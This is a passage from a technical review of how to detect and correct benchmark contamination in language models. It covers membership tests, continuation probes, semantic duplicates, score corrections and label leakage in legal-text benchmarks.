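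Researchers without access to the training data sometimes search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 MMLU questions. They flagged a question if the first five search results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word runs. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. They then hid a wrong answer option or a word of the question and asked six models to fill it in, which flagged 72.5% of the same 513 questions on average.

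The higher figure is hard to accept as a contamination rate because language models can often guess a missing word from its context. The study had no newly written questions to show how often that happens. The lower figure counts questions that are on the web, but a model may not have trained on those pages.

### Membership tests

Pretraining and supervised tuning raise the probability that a model gives to the texts in its training data. A membership test uses this to classify an item as seen or unseen:

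1. Calculate a score from the probabilities that the model gives to the item's tokens. The simplest score is the average log-probability.
2. Correct the score for how predictable the text is anyway, because a model also gives high probabilities to plain or repetitive text it has never seen. One method divides by the size of the text after compression with the program zlib.
3. Classify the item as seen if the score passes a threshold, preferably one chosen with items whose status the tester knows.

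Researchers compare such tests by their AUC, the probability that a random seen item gets a higher score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Shi and Xiang's team compared 18 tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. The team ran them on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using seen and unseen texts matched as closely as possible in wording, date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, and no newer test beat the old zlib method. Such tests perform poorly partly because models train on huge corpora and usually process each text only once, according to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025).

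Some benchmarks are much easier to detect than web pages. Among the better tests, the average AUC was 0.88 for problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and 0.57 for web pages about mathematics. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the difference, since ordinary web pages occurred nine times each in the training data and were still harder to detect than competition problems that occurred 1.5 times on average.

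### False positives from a poor reference set

These results depend on the close match between seen and unseen texts. In a common older design, the seen texts are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the unseen ones are from after 2023. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a finding by Debeshee Das and colleagues that a classifier can reach a high AUC on such a split without querying the model, because it only has to recognise newer texts.

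Shi and Xiang's team found that dropping the matching introduced errors of as much as 0.42 in the AUC of some tests. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the simplest test rose by 0.29 and that of the zlib method fell by 0.31.

The same problem affects tests of whole benchmarks. Auditors mostly want to know whether a model was trained on a benchmark, so they can combine weak evidence from many items. LLM Dataset Inference compares a suspect set with a reference set of similar texts that the model wasn't trained on. It combines several membership scores and tests whether the suspect items score higher on average than the reference items, by more than chance would explain.

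Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried this method and two others on 25 models. They could check 335 of the results against known training data, and 201 of those (60%) were correct. The table totals their results by method and counts inconclusive results as wrong.

| Method | Evidence of exposure | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Suspect items score higher than real unseen items | 105 of 144 |
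| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Suspect items differ from machine-written imitations by more than their wording | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | Showing the model other items from the dataset makes an item less predictable | 71 of 144 |

LLM Dataset Inference got 28 of 32 results correct on subsets of a well-known pretraining corpus, where it had a good reference set. It did worse on OLMo 2, with 12 of 18 correct, while always answering "not trained on it" would have got 15. OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test, yet the method flagged all three sets as trained on in all three model sizes.

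The false positives probably come from differences between a benchmark's training and test questions, since the auditors used the test questions as the reference set. Suppose that exposure raises an item's score by Δ, that the model saw a fraction α of the suspect set, and that the two sets would differ by δ even for a model that had seen neither. The expected difference between their average scores is then

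α·Δ + δ

The method attributes the whole difference to exposure. But even if α is zero, the suspect questions may be slightly easier, with δ equal to a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 items in each set, the expected difference is then 2.2 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, well below Zarzecki and colleagues' threshold of 0.1. Larger sets make this kind of false positive more likely.

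The other methods had different problems. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small model to write its reference set, but a benchmark has too little text to train that model well. When the team repeated the test on the pretraining corpus with reference text from a better-trained model, correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. CoDeC separated pretraining sources from unseen benchmarks fairly well on average, but it gave nearly the same score to the seen and unseen parts of one dataset.

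Auditors can check a reference set by training a text-only classifier to tell it from the suspect set. If the classifier succeeds, the sets are too different. But the classifier may miss a difference in difficulty, so I would also run the whole test on a model released before the benchmark. A positive result on that model must come from a difference between the sets.

### When a membership test finds nothing

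A benchmark may be clean, or the test may be too weak to detect the exposure. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for how many items an audit needs. Let e be the difference in average score between seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. To detect exposure 80% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5%, an audit needs about

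m = (2.49 / (α·e))²

items, if it already knows the average score of unseen items precisely. The table applies this to two tests and assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for seen and unseen items.

| AUC of the test | e | Items needed if the model saw all of them | Items needed if it saw 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 0.53 | 0.10 | 620 | 62,000 |

MATH-500 has 500 items and HumanEval has 164, too few for an audit of either to reliably detect exposure to a tenth of its items. The formula also somewhat underestimates how many items an audit needs. In nine suitable combinations of model and text, it gave between 54% and 86% of the number Shihab and colleagues estimated was needed.

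The form of the exposure also affects what a test can detect. The same team further trained a small model on four copies each of 200 reading questions, and compared it with a model that had the same extra training without them. The contamination widened the gap between trained and held-out questions by about 1.0 standardised units when the copies were exact and 0.7 when they were paraphrases, but had no measurable effect when they contained only the answers. So a membership test can detect some rewordings that a search for copies misses, at least in a small model trained on them repeatedly.

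### Order tests and continuation probes

In a 2024 paper on proving test-set contamination, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed an order test that doesn't need a reference set. A benchmark file lists its items in some order, and a model that trained on the file may give this order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The tester calculates the probability of the items in the published order and in, say, 199 random orders. If the published order has the highest probability, the p-value is 1 in 200.

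If the order of items in a test file carries no meaning, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than shuffled orders. If the file groups questions by subject, the tester should shuffle only within subjects. The test fails to detect exposure if the developer shuffled the items before training or the model was trained on them one at a time from different web pages.

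Continuation probes look for more direct evidence. The audit in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, used one on 20 benchmarks and four public base models from Chinese companies. It worked as follows:

1. Give the model a few solved examples and one test question.
2. Let it keep writing after it has answered, up to a fixed length. A base model will usually continue with more questions in the same format.
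3. Compare each new question with the benchmark's test set, leaving out everything that was in the prompt.
4. Count a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options or context, and the reference answer. Differences in capital letters and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count.

The completion test on MATH-500 gave the model the first 60% of a problem, whereas here the prompt contains no part of the leaked item. The table shows the share of each test set that the models reproduced.

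| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA, school science | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande, ambiguous pronouns | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

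The HumanEval results are very hard to explain unless the model saw the test items in training. After solving one problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in the order of the test file, with their reference programs and the file's misspelling of "example". The probe can't show how the items got into the training data or whether anyone put them there on purpose, since copies of HumanEval are easy to find online.

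The exception is WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one pair about two surgeons of different skill, one sentence is about who gets the easier cases and the other is about who gets the harder ones. A model that sees one sentence in the prompt can write the other without having seen it before. All four models reproduced about the same share of these sentences, including the two models with almost no matches on most other benchmarks, so these matches shouldn't count as leaks.

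The strict rule also misses many reproduced questions. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval but grades them with more tests, and its reference programs can differ. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the matching program. Coverage also depends on the output limit. The models could write 4,096 tokens on each GPQA question but only 256 on each MMLU question, which left room for very few new items. The coverage figures are therefore better for comparing models on one benchmark than for comparing benchmarks.

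A count of zero reproduced items doesn't show that the training data were free of them, a caveat stated in the audit. The model may have trained on the items in another format or order, so the prompt doesn't elicit them. For example, none of the four models reproduced a MATH-500 problem together with its answer, but the probe never gave them the beginning of a problem to complete.

### Recall of hidden test rules

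Chat models and agents usually stop after answering, so continuation probes work poorly on them. Auditors can instead check their output for grading details that the task didn't provide. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents tasks to carry out on a computer and grades them with hidden tests. In one task, the agent has to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The tests limit how high and low each of the four voices may go. The instructions don't mention these limits, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges as if they did.

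*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used an automatic judge to count such cases, following an earlier report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned a hidden rule in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the auditors wrote the start of each model's reasoning and had it list its instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

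Some of these may be good guesses, since many harmony textbooks give the usual ranges of choir voices. The newer model might also guess better than its predecessor. Schaeffer and Räuker have stronger evidence, because they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and Kimi K3.1 kept applying that rule.

### Detection after reinforcement learning

Contamination is harder to detect when it happens during reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that the model learns from rewards for its own answers, so training doesn't directly raise the probability of a reference text. In their experiments, detection tests based on probabilities mostly performed about as well as guessing.

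They proposed a method called Self-Critique. It assumes that a model settles on one line of reasoning for problems that it practised with rewards. The tester asks for a solution, then shows the model this solution and asks for a different one. At each token, the tester calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p·ln p

where p runs over the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. If the entropies follow a similar pattern in both solutions, the model probably repeated itself, and the method flags the problem.

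Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, but some of the test sets were tiny. The researchers put half of the 30 AIME 2024 problems into training, and an AUC from 15 seen and 15 unseen problems has a standard error of about 0.09.

Later studies didn't reproduce the result. Shi and Xiang's team got 0.47 for Self-Critique on OLMo 2. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, got 0.504 after training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on more than 2.5 million examples, in three stages ending with reinforcement learning. They randomly held back items from the same datasets, so the seen and unseen items were well matched. The best of their 12 methods averaged only 0.529 over the three stages. Earlier experiments often trained models repeatedly on small datasets, which leaves stronger traces than one pass over a large dataset.

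Reinforcement learning can also hide earlier contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors that worked after supervised tuning became weaker after later reinforcement learning, while the inflated scores remained. *LaRA* (2026) looks for traces in the model's internal layers, which requires access to the weights. It was tested on 30 seen problems per model, which is too few to rely on yet. For a current reasoning model, a negative result from any of these detectors is therefore very weak evidence that the model's training data were clean.

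### Newly written items

Anyone who can query a model can test it on new items similar to a benchmark's public ones. If the new items are equally hard and the model does worse on them, it probably had some advantage on the public items. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which accuracy fell by up to 13% on a private set that imitated GSM8K. This comparison doesn't require token probabilities, and it still shows a drop after reinforcement learning as long as the model's score on the public items remains inflated.

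A drop in score on new test items doesn't prove that the original items were in the training data. The model may have been tuned to the benchmark's style, or the new items may be harder than intended, as with the altered coding tasks in MaxxBench. There may also be no drop even if the model has seen the original items, because it could have solved them anyway. Keeping the new items private protects them from leaking but makes the result harder for others to verify.

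### Which method to use

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable evidence. Without them, the choice of method depends on what the auditor can access.

| Access | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full training data | Search for 13-word runs, then an embedding search with a judge | Cost, and errors by the judge |
| Token probabilities and closely matched unseen items | LLM Dataset Inference, with a text-only classifier as a check | False positives if the sets differ |
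| Token probabilities but no matched items | Order test | Needs training data that kept the order of the file |
| Text output of a base model | Continuation probe | Finds only what the model recites |
| Text output of a chat model or agent | Newly written items, and a check for hidden test rules | New items may differ in difficulty |

A team that claims transfer should run its chosen detection method on the model from before source training, because reinforcement learning on the source can hide signs of contamination. It should also always search its own source data for test items. A test item there raises only the score after source training, so its whole effect looks like transfer.

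## Measuring how much exposure raised the target score

Finding a target item in the training data doesn't settle how much it raised the score. The model may have been able to solve the item anyway, or it may have forgotten it. What we want to know is the effect of exposure:

exposure effect = A(model trained with the items) − A(same model trained without them)

The effect of exposure, like the transfer effect, is a difference in score between two versions of one model, in this case one exposed and one unexposed. For a single item, the effect is 0 if both versions are right or both are wrong, 1 if only the exposed version is right, and −1 if only the unexposed version is right. Usually only the exposed version exists, so researchers must build the other one or estimate its score.

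Experiments with deliberate leaks show that exposure and score are only loosely related. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Models that saw up to 10 copies scored barely higher than uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies scores jumped to near the maximum. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that even when a benchmark question is repeated 12 times, enough further training on other text can remove any significant effect on accuracy.

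Exposure can even lower a score. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, fine-tuned a small model on 100 multiple-choice science questions from ARC, with the options listed and the correct letter at the end. Their test never shows the list and instead checks which option's text the model finds most likely after the question. Compared with questions that had not leaked, accuracy on the leaked ones fell by 22 points, because the model had learned to favour whichever option came first. When the training records contained the question and the text of the right answer, the same 100 questions gained 49 points. (The second run broke the study's own rule against further ARC experiments, which the paper discloses.)

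### Tasks whose answers can't be worked out

It is hard to tell whether a model remembered the answer to a real question or worked it out. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,048 invented tasks that no model can solve by skill. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write a small database query or Python function with one value missing. A function might return all records with a value of at least 3, 5, 7 or 9.
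2. Give the task a unique key, and decide privately which of the four values belongs to that key. The model sees the task, the key and the four values, but nothing that indicates the right one.
3. Run the program with each value on hidden test data. Keep the task only if one value passes every test and each of the others fails at least a quarter of them.
4. Divide the tasks into two halves and train two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a pretrained model. Adapter A trains on the answers to one half and adapter B on the answers to the other. Their remaining training data are matched in size and kind.
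5. Test both adapters on all the tasks, with 16 attempts at each.

For each task f, let E be the share of correct attempts by the adapter that saw the answer, and U the share by the adapter that didn't. The exposure effect is the average difference over all N tasks:

effect = (1/N) · Σ (E_f − U_f)

If one adapter gets a task right in 7 of 16 attempts and the other in 4 of 16, that task contributes a difference of 19 percentage points. Task difficulty cancels out because both adapters attempt the same task. General effects of tuning, such as tidier output, largely cancel out too because both models were tuned.

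Singh ran this on two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The last two columns give the effect on reworded tasks. A paraphrase changes the wording, while a structural change renames things such as tables, columns or data fields.

| Model and task type | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect | Paraphrase | Structural change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 pp | 3.21 pp | 3.28 pp |
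| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 pp | 7.50 pp | 2.80 pp |
| Gemma, database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 pp | 10.31 pp | 5.60 pp |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 pp | 4.09 pp | 4.51 pp |

Without exposure, the models score at chance, as expected. With exposure, they improve in every row, by more than chance variation between tasks would explain. But they recalled few of the answers, even though each one appeared 64 times in training. If a model recalls the answer on a fraction r of its attempts and guesses on the rest, the effect of exposure is 0.75·r, so the measured effects put r between 4% and 14%.

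These effect sizes don't apply to ordinary benchmarks because they depend on the study's settings, which included running the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength. Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the results also don't measure variation between training runs. The study presents its figures as the effect of one controlled kind of fine-tuning and doesn't estimate the effect of contamination from the web.

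The reworded tasks matter most for claims of transfer, because evaluators often reword a benchmark to check that a model has learned the skill and not just the text. Here there was no skill to learn, yet the paraphrased tasks showed the same gain as the originals. The design partly explains this. Every version of a task keeps its key, and half of the leaked records paired the key with its value and left out the task, so a model that has learned the key can ignore everything else. Still, structural changes cut the effect by about half or more in two of the four rows, so the surrounding text must have helped there. Real questions don't have keys, but a distinctive set of names and numbers might also let a model recall a leaked answer.

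### Leaked answers under new wording

Opoku and Banahene's experiments on GSM8K suggest that real questions behave similarly. They wrote two paraphrases of each of 200 problems, keeping the same numbers and answer. They then fine-tuned four small models on the original wording of 100 of the problems, with four training runs per model. Fine-tuning can damage a model's arithmetic in general, so they subtracted the score change on the other 100.

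| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 pp | 15.4 pp | 8.9 pp |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 pp | 4.0 pp | 8.5 pp |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 pp | 36.1 pp | 9.9 pp |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 pp | 21.3 pp | −3.3 pp |
| Average | 25.2 pp | 19.2 pp | 6.0 pp |

An auditor who compares scores on the original questions with scores on paraphrases measures only the effect in the last column. On average, this misses 76% of the full effect, with a wide interval from 50% to 113%. For StableLM, the audit would even show an effect in the wrong direction. The OLMo figures are harder to interpret because in one run the model lost 34 points on the problems that hadn't leaked. Much of its "gain" is the absence of this decline on the leaked problems.

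On ARC, the successful leak raised the score by 49 points on the original wording and by 51 points when Opoku and Banahene rewrote the questions but kept the answer options. When they rewrote the options too, the gain fell to 24 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues' contaminated models, by contrast, fell back to almost zero when the problems had new wording or new numbers, however many copies they had trained on. This is probably because the models, which had at most 344 million parameters, couldn't do competition mathematics at all. They could reproduce a solution but couldn't connect a reworded problem to it. Opoku and Banahene's models are larger and were trained on the leaked items at a later stage, when they could already follow a word problem. Current models are presumably closer to Opoku and Banahene's.

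Changing the numbers in a question is a better test than paraphrasing it, because the correct answer changes and a remembered one is then wrong. Newly written items also help when the leaked text was itself a paraphrase. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed 74 models that other researchers had tuned with known kinds of contamination. Models tuned on the original test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the originals than on paraphrases, after subtracting the gap a clean model shows. For models tuned on the paraphrased test, this measure was −9.1 points, so it missed their contamination completely. Comparing their accuracy on the paraphrases with their accuracy on newly generated items gave 33.4 points.

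In that paper, 47 public models ranked almost identically on the original and paraphrased questions (a correlation of 0.997), and their rankings on newly generated items were close too (0.972). If all models have seen a benchmark to about the same extent, their scores rise together and the order stays the same. This is no reassurance for a team whose source data contain target items, because those items raise only the score of the model after source training.

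### Semantic duplicates

A training item can show how to solve a test item without sharing any of its text. The programming benchmark MBPP includes an exercise on flattening a nested list. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a program in Olmo 3's training data that does the same thing with different variable names and a different method. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a more general problem that includes the test problem also counts.

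The team ran an embedding search over all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, using a language model to judge duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competition site. The true share for CodeForces may be higher, because the judge missed a fair number of duplicates the researchers had labelled by hand and the search covered little of the pretraining data.

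These figures depend on the broad definition. MBPP consists of short exercises for beginners, and any large collection of programs will contain code that flattens a list. A programmer who had read that much code would also have seen every exercise in some form, and few people would call that cheating.

Standard filters catch very few semantic duplicates. The best single method, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and a search for shared runs of 13 words removed 6.1%. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, which probably removed some duplicates that these methods can catch, so the filters may do somewhat better on raw text.

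### Shallow generalisation

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. They call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to the unseen half but not to the related benchmark. In that case, the model has learned something that helps with this benchmark but not with the wider ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

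The clearest case is MuSR, a set of murder mysteries generated from logical outlines. Its semantic duplicates are new stories written from the same outlines. In the table, the related benchmarks are TrueDetective for MuSR, HumanEval for MBPP, and ARC-Challenge's science questions for ZebraLogic's logic puzzles.

| Training items | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark, before and after |
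|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, new stories | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |

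Training on either kind of duplicate raised scores on both halves of MuSR by about 20 points. Training on other texts with similar embeddings changed the score by less than 3 points, so a similar topic isn't enough to produce the larger gain.

The evidence that the gain was shallow is weaker. Blind guessing gets about 24% on TrueDetective, and Olmo 3 started at 28%. A test this hard for the model could easily miss a real improvement in solving mysteries. ARC-Challenge is a poor match for logic puzzles, and at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set was already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error the developers have since fixed. HumanEval is the best-matched of the three related benchmarks, and its score rose by almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. The paper treats the flat scores as only weak evidence against transfer.

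More charitably, the MuSR result may show that the model learned to solve this kind of mystery from the 125 training examples, which included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. The unseen half contains new mysteries of the same kind, so a gain there is real learning, much like the practice on multiple-choice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied. Presenting that gain as better reasoning in general is misleading.

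A second experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They fine-tuned one copy of each of three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and another copy on the same set with 500 examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. The table shows each contaminated model's lead over its clean counterpart after ten passes through the data.

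| Model | Lead on seen half | Lead on unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 pp | 11.4 pp |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 pp | 9.9 pp |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 pp | 11.4 pp |

For Olmo, part of the lead on the unseen half arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. This did not happen with the two Qwen models.

The two columns suggest that only 3 to 6 points of the gain depended on having seen a particular mystery, and that the rest came from practice on the type. LeakScale can't detect the gain from practice, because knowing the answer to one of its tasks doesn't help a model answer another. Comparisons of leaked and unleaked items in a single model, such as Opoku and Banahene's, subtract that gain.

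The realistic rate comes from MBPP, however. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's post-training data or in the pretraining sample, and a long mystery surely has fewer duplicates on the web than a programming exercise about lists. The gain of 10 to 11 points on unseen items is therefore what MuSR would gain if its items were as widely duplicated as MBPP's. It doesn't measure how inflated any published MuSR score is.

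### Giving leaked items no credit

A team that finds target items in its own source data can measure their effect directly by repeating the source training with those items replaced by unrelated ones and comparing the two scores. If the items are in the pretraining data, this would require pretraining the model again. Outsiders can't do that and developers can rarely afford it, so they have to correct the score instead.

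*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes a correction called the Anti-Hack score. If the model reproduced an item in the continuation probe, the score counts that item as wrong but keeps it in the total. The table gives averages over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
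| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base drops from first place to last. But the adjusted score counts every leaked item as wrong, and the model surely wouldn't have failed them all without exposure. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE falls from 98.6% to 14.2%. The other three models, which reproduced none of these questions in full, scored between 88% and 96%, so ERNIE would probably have answered most of them correctly too. If it would have earned about 70% of the lost credit without exposure, its average would be about 80, level with the best original score among the others.

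The result also depends on what counts as leaked. If reproducing the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's average falls further, to 60.93. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 3.7% on HumanEval but 78.7% on HumanEval+, which has the same questions but not all the same reference programs. The WinoGrande matches also lower the score, although they aren't evidence of a leak. They account for about a third of the small losses of the DeepSeek and Hy3 models.

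The Anti-Hack score is more useful as one end of a range. If the probe found every leaked item that mattered, and exposure never made an answer worse, the clean score lies between the Anti-Hack score and the original. For DeepSeek's model that range is 1.5 points wide, which is narrow enough for most purposes. For ERNIE it is 16.6 points wide and includes the original scores of all three rival models.

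### Spiking the training data

A better correction has to estimate what the model would have answered without the leak. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, suggest that developers deliberately contaminate their own models slightly, by inserting some test items into the training data, each a known number of times, and keeping others out. Comparing the two groups shows how memorised items differ from unseen ones in that model.

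The correction uses two estimates for each item i. The first is cᵢ, the probability that the item was in the training data. It comes from a membership test, whose score s is converted into a probability by

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

with a and b fitted to the spiked items. The second is pᵢ, the probability that the model would have been right without exposure. This comes from another language model's confidence in the correct answer, adjusted to match the first model's results on clean items. If yᵢ is 1 when the actual answer was right and 0 when it was wrong, there are four ways to estimate the clean score.

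| Method | Formula | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | average of yᵢ | Exposure had no effect |
| Down-weighting | Σ(1 − cᵢ)·yᵢ / Σ(1 − cᵢ) | Leaked and clean items are equally hard |
| Imputation | average of pᵢ | The other model predicts correctness well on every item |
| Combined | average of cᵢ·pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)·yᵢ | Both estimates are roughly right |

The combined method gives the Anti-Hack score when cᵢ is 1 for reproduced items and 0 for all others, and pᵢ is 0 for every item.

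Wei and colleagues tested the methods on Hubble, a family of models that come in pairs. Only one model in each pair trained on copies of test items, so the true clean score is known. They drew test sets of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them leaked, and calculated each method's typical error in percentage points.

| Leaked items | No correction | Down-weighting | Imputation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
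| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

The combined method works very well when the leaked items are a random selection and are repeated many times. It does less well on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where it reduces the error under heavy contamination from 24.0 points to 9.1. If only easy items leak, any correction makes the score less accurate, because the model would have solved those items anyway. All the methods leave a large error when only hard items leak. A developer who doesn't know which items tend to leak can't be sure that the corrected score is more accurate than the original.

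As before, membership tests do badly on text that is repeated only a few times. The best one has an AUC of 0.56 for MMLU items that occur once, 0.79 at 16 copies and 1.00 at 64 or more. The poor detection of single copies matters less because one copy hardly raises the score. About ten spiked items are enough to fit the membership test, and spiked Wikipedia passages often work nearly as well as items from the benchmark itself. Estimating pᵢ takes several hundred clean items.

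Only a developer can spike a model, and only before training. The tests covered only exact copies, so they don't show whether the method can correct for semantic duplicates. Wei and colleagues also deliberately exclude gains on items that didn't leak, because they regard these gains as part of generalisation. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment at realistic rates, these gains made up the larger part of the total gain.

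### Correcting a transfer effect

The invented team could use these corrections too. Suppose it finds that 20 of its 100 science questions have semantic duplicates in the mathematics source data, perhaps because some word problems were about physics. Before tuning, the model solved 11 of these 20 questions and 44 of the other 80. After tuning, it solved 18 of the 20 and 52 of the 80.

| Treatment of the 20 questions | Before tuning | After tuning | Transfer effect |
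|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 55 | 70 | +15 pp |
| No credit after tuning only | 55 | 52 | −3 pp |
| No credit before or after | 44 | 52 | +8 pp |
| Estimated credit after tuning (13 of 20) | 55 | 65 | +10 pp |

The second row is a mistake, since it penalises the tuned model for questions it could partly solve beforehand. The third row treats both versions alike, but a fifth of the test cannot show any improvement. The last row requires an estimate of how many of the 20 questions the tuned model would have solved without the duplicates. If that number is about 13, exposure to those questions accounts for 5 of the 15 points.

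None of the rows shows whether the duplicates also helped with the other 80 questions, as the mysteries did in MuSR. To find out, the team would have to repeat the source training without the duplicates.

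## Checking the target task for leaked labels

A model that never trained on the target's test items can still get the answers without doing the task. An answer may be in the text of the question, on a web page that the model finds during the test, or in notes from another model. Target labels can also affect the result when a team uses them to choose which trained model to report.

For each kind of leak, evaluators can run a similar check by blocking the route through which labels could leak, leaving everything else unchanged and repeating the test. A team that claims transfer should do this both before and after source training, because that training may teach the model to exploit the leak better.

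### Labels in the input

Courts publish millions of decisions, each filed under a type of court, a form of decision or a subject area. A benchmark can use these categories as labels, so nobody has to label the texts by hand, but the text often contains the label. For example, a Polish judgment has the word *wyrok* ("judgment") as its heading, and a decision of the French Cour de cassation opens with the court's name.

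Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, measured this for decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The first check was a keyword scan that uses no model:

1. Take the first 1,500 characters of the text that the models see.
2. Look for the names of the possible labels, and answer with the longest one that occurs.
3. If none occurs, answer with the most common label.

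One Dutch task is to distinguish court rulings from advisory opinions. The scan classified 96% of these correctly, compared with 50% for always choosing the more common label.

A scan shows that the answer is in the document, but not that a model uses it. Ovcharov therefore replaced the label names, in all their grammatical forms, with a neutral placeholder and reran the same nine models on the masked documents. Masking changed 6 to 10 words per document on average and lowered the scan's score to about that of always giving the most common label, or below it.

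| Task | Scan before and after masking | Median change, nine models | Largest loss | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, form of decision | 96.5%, 51.2% | −15.6 pp | 47.5 pp | −0.1 pp |
| French, type of court | 83.9%, 33.2% | −1.1 pp | 6.7 pp | 0.0 pp |
| Polish, form of decision | 66.5%, 33.2% | −8.3 pp | 11.6 pp | −0.8 pp |
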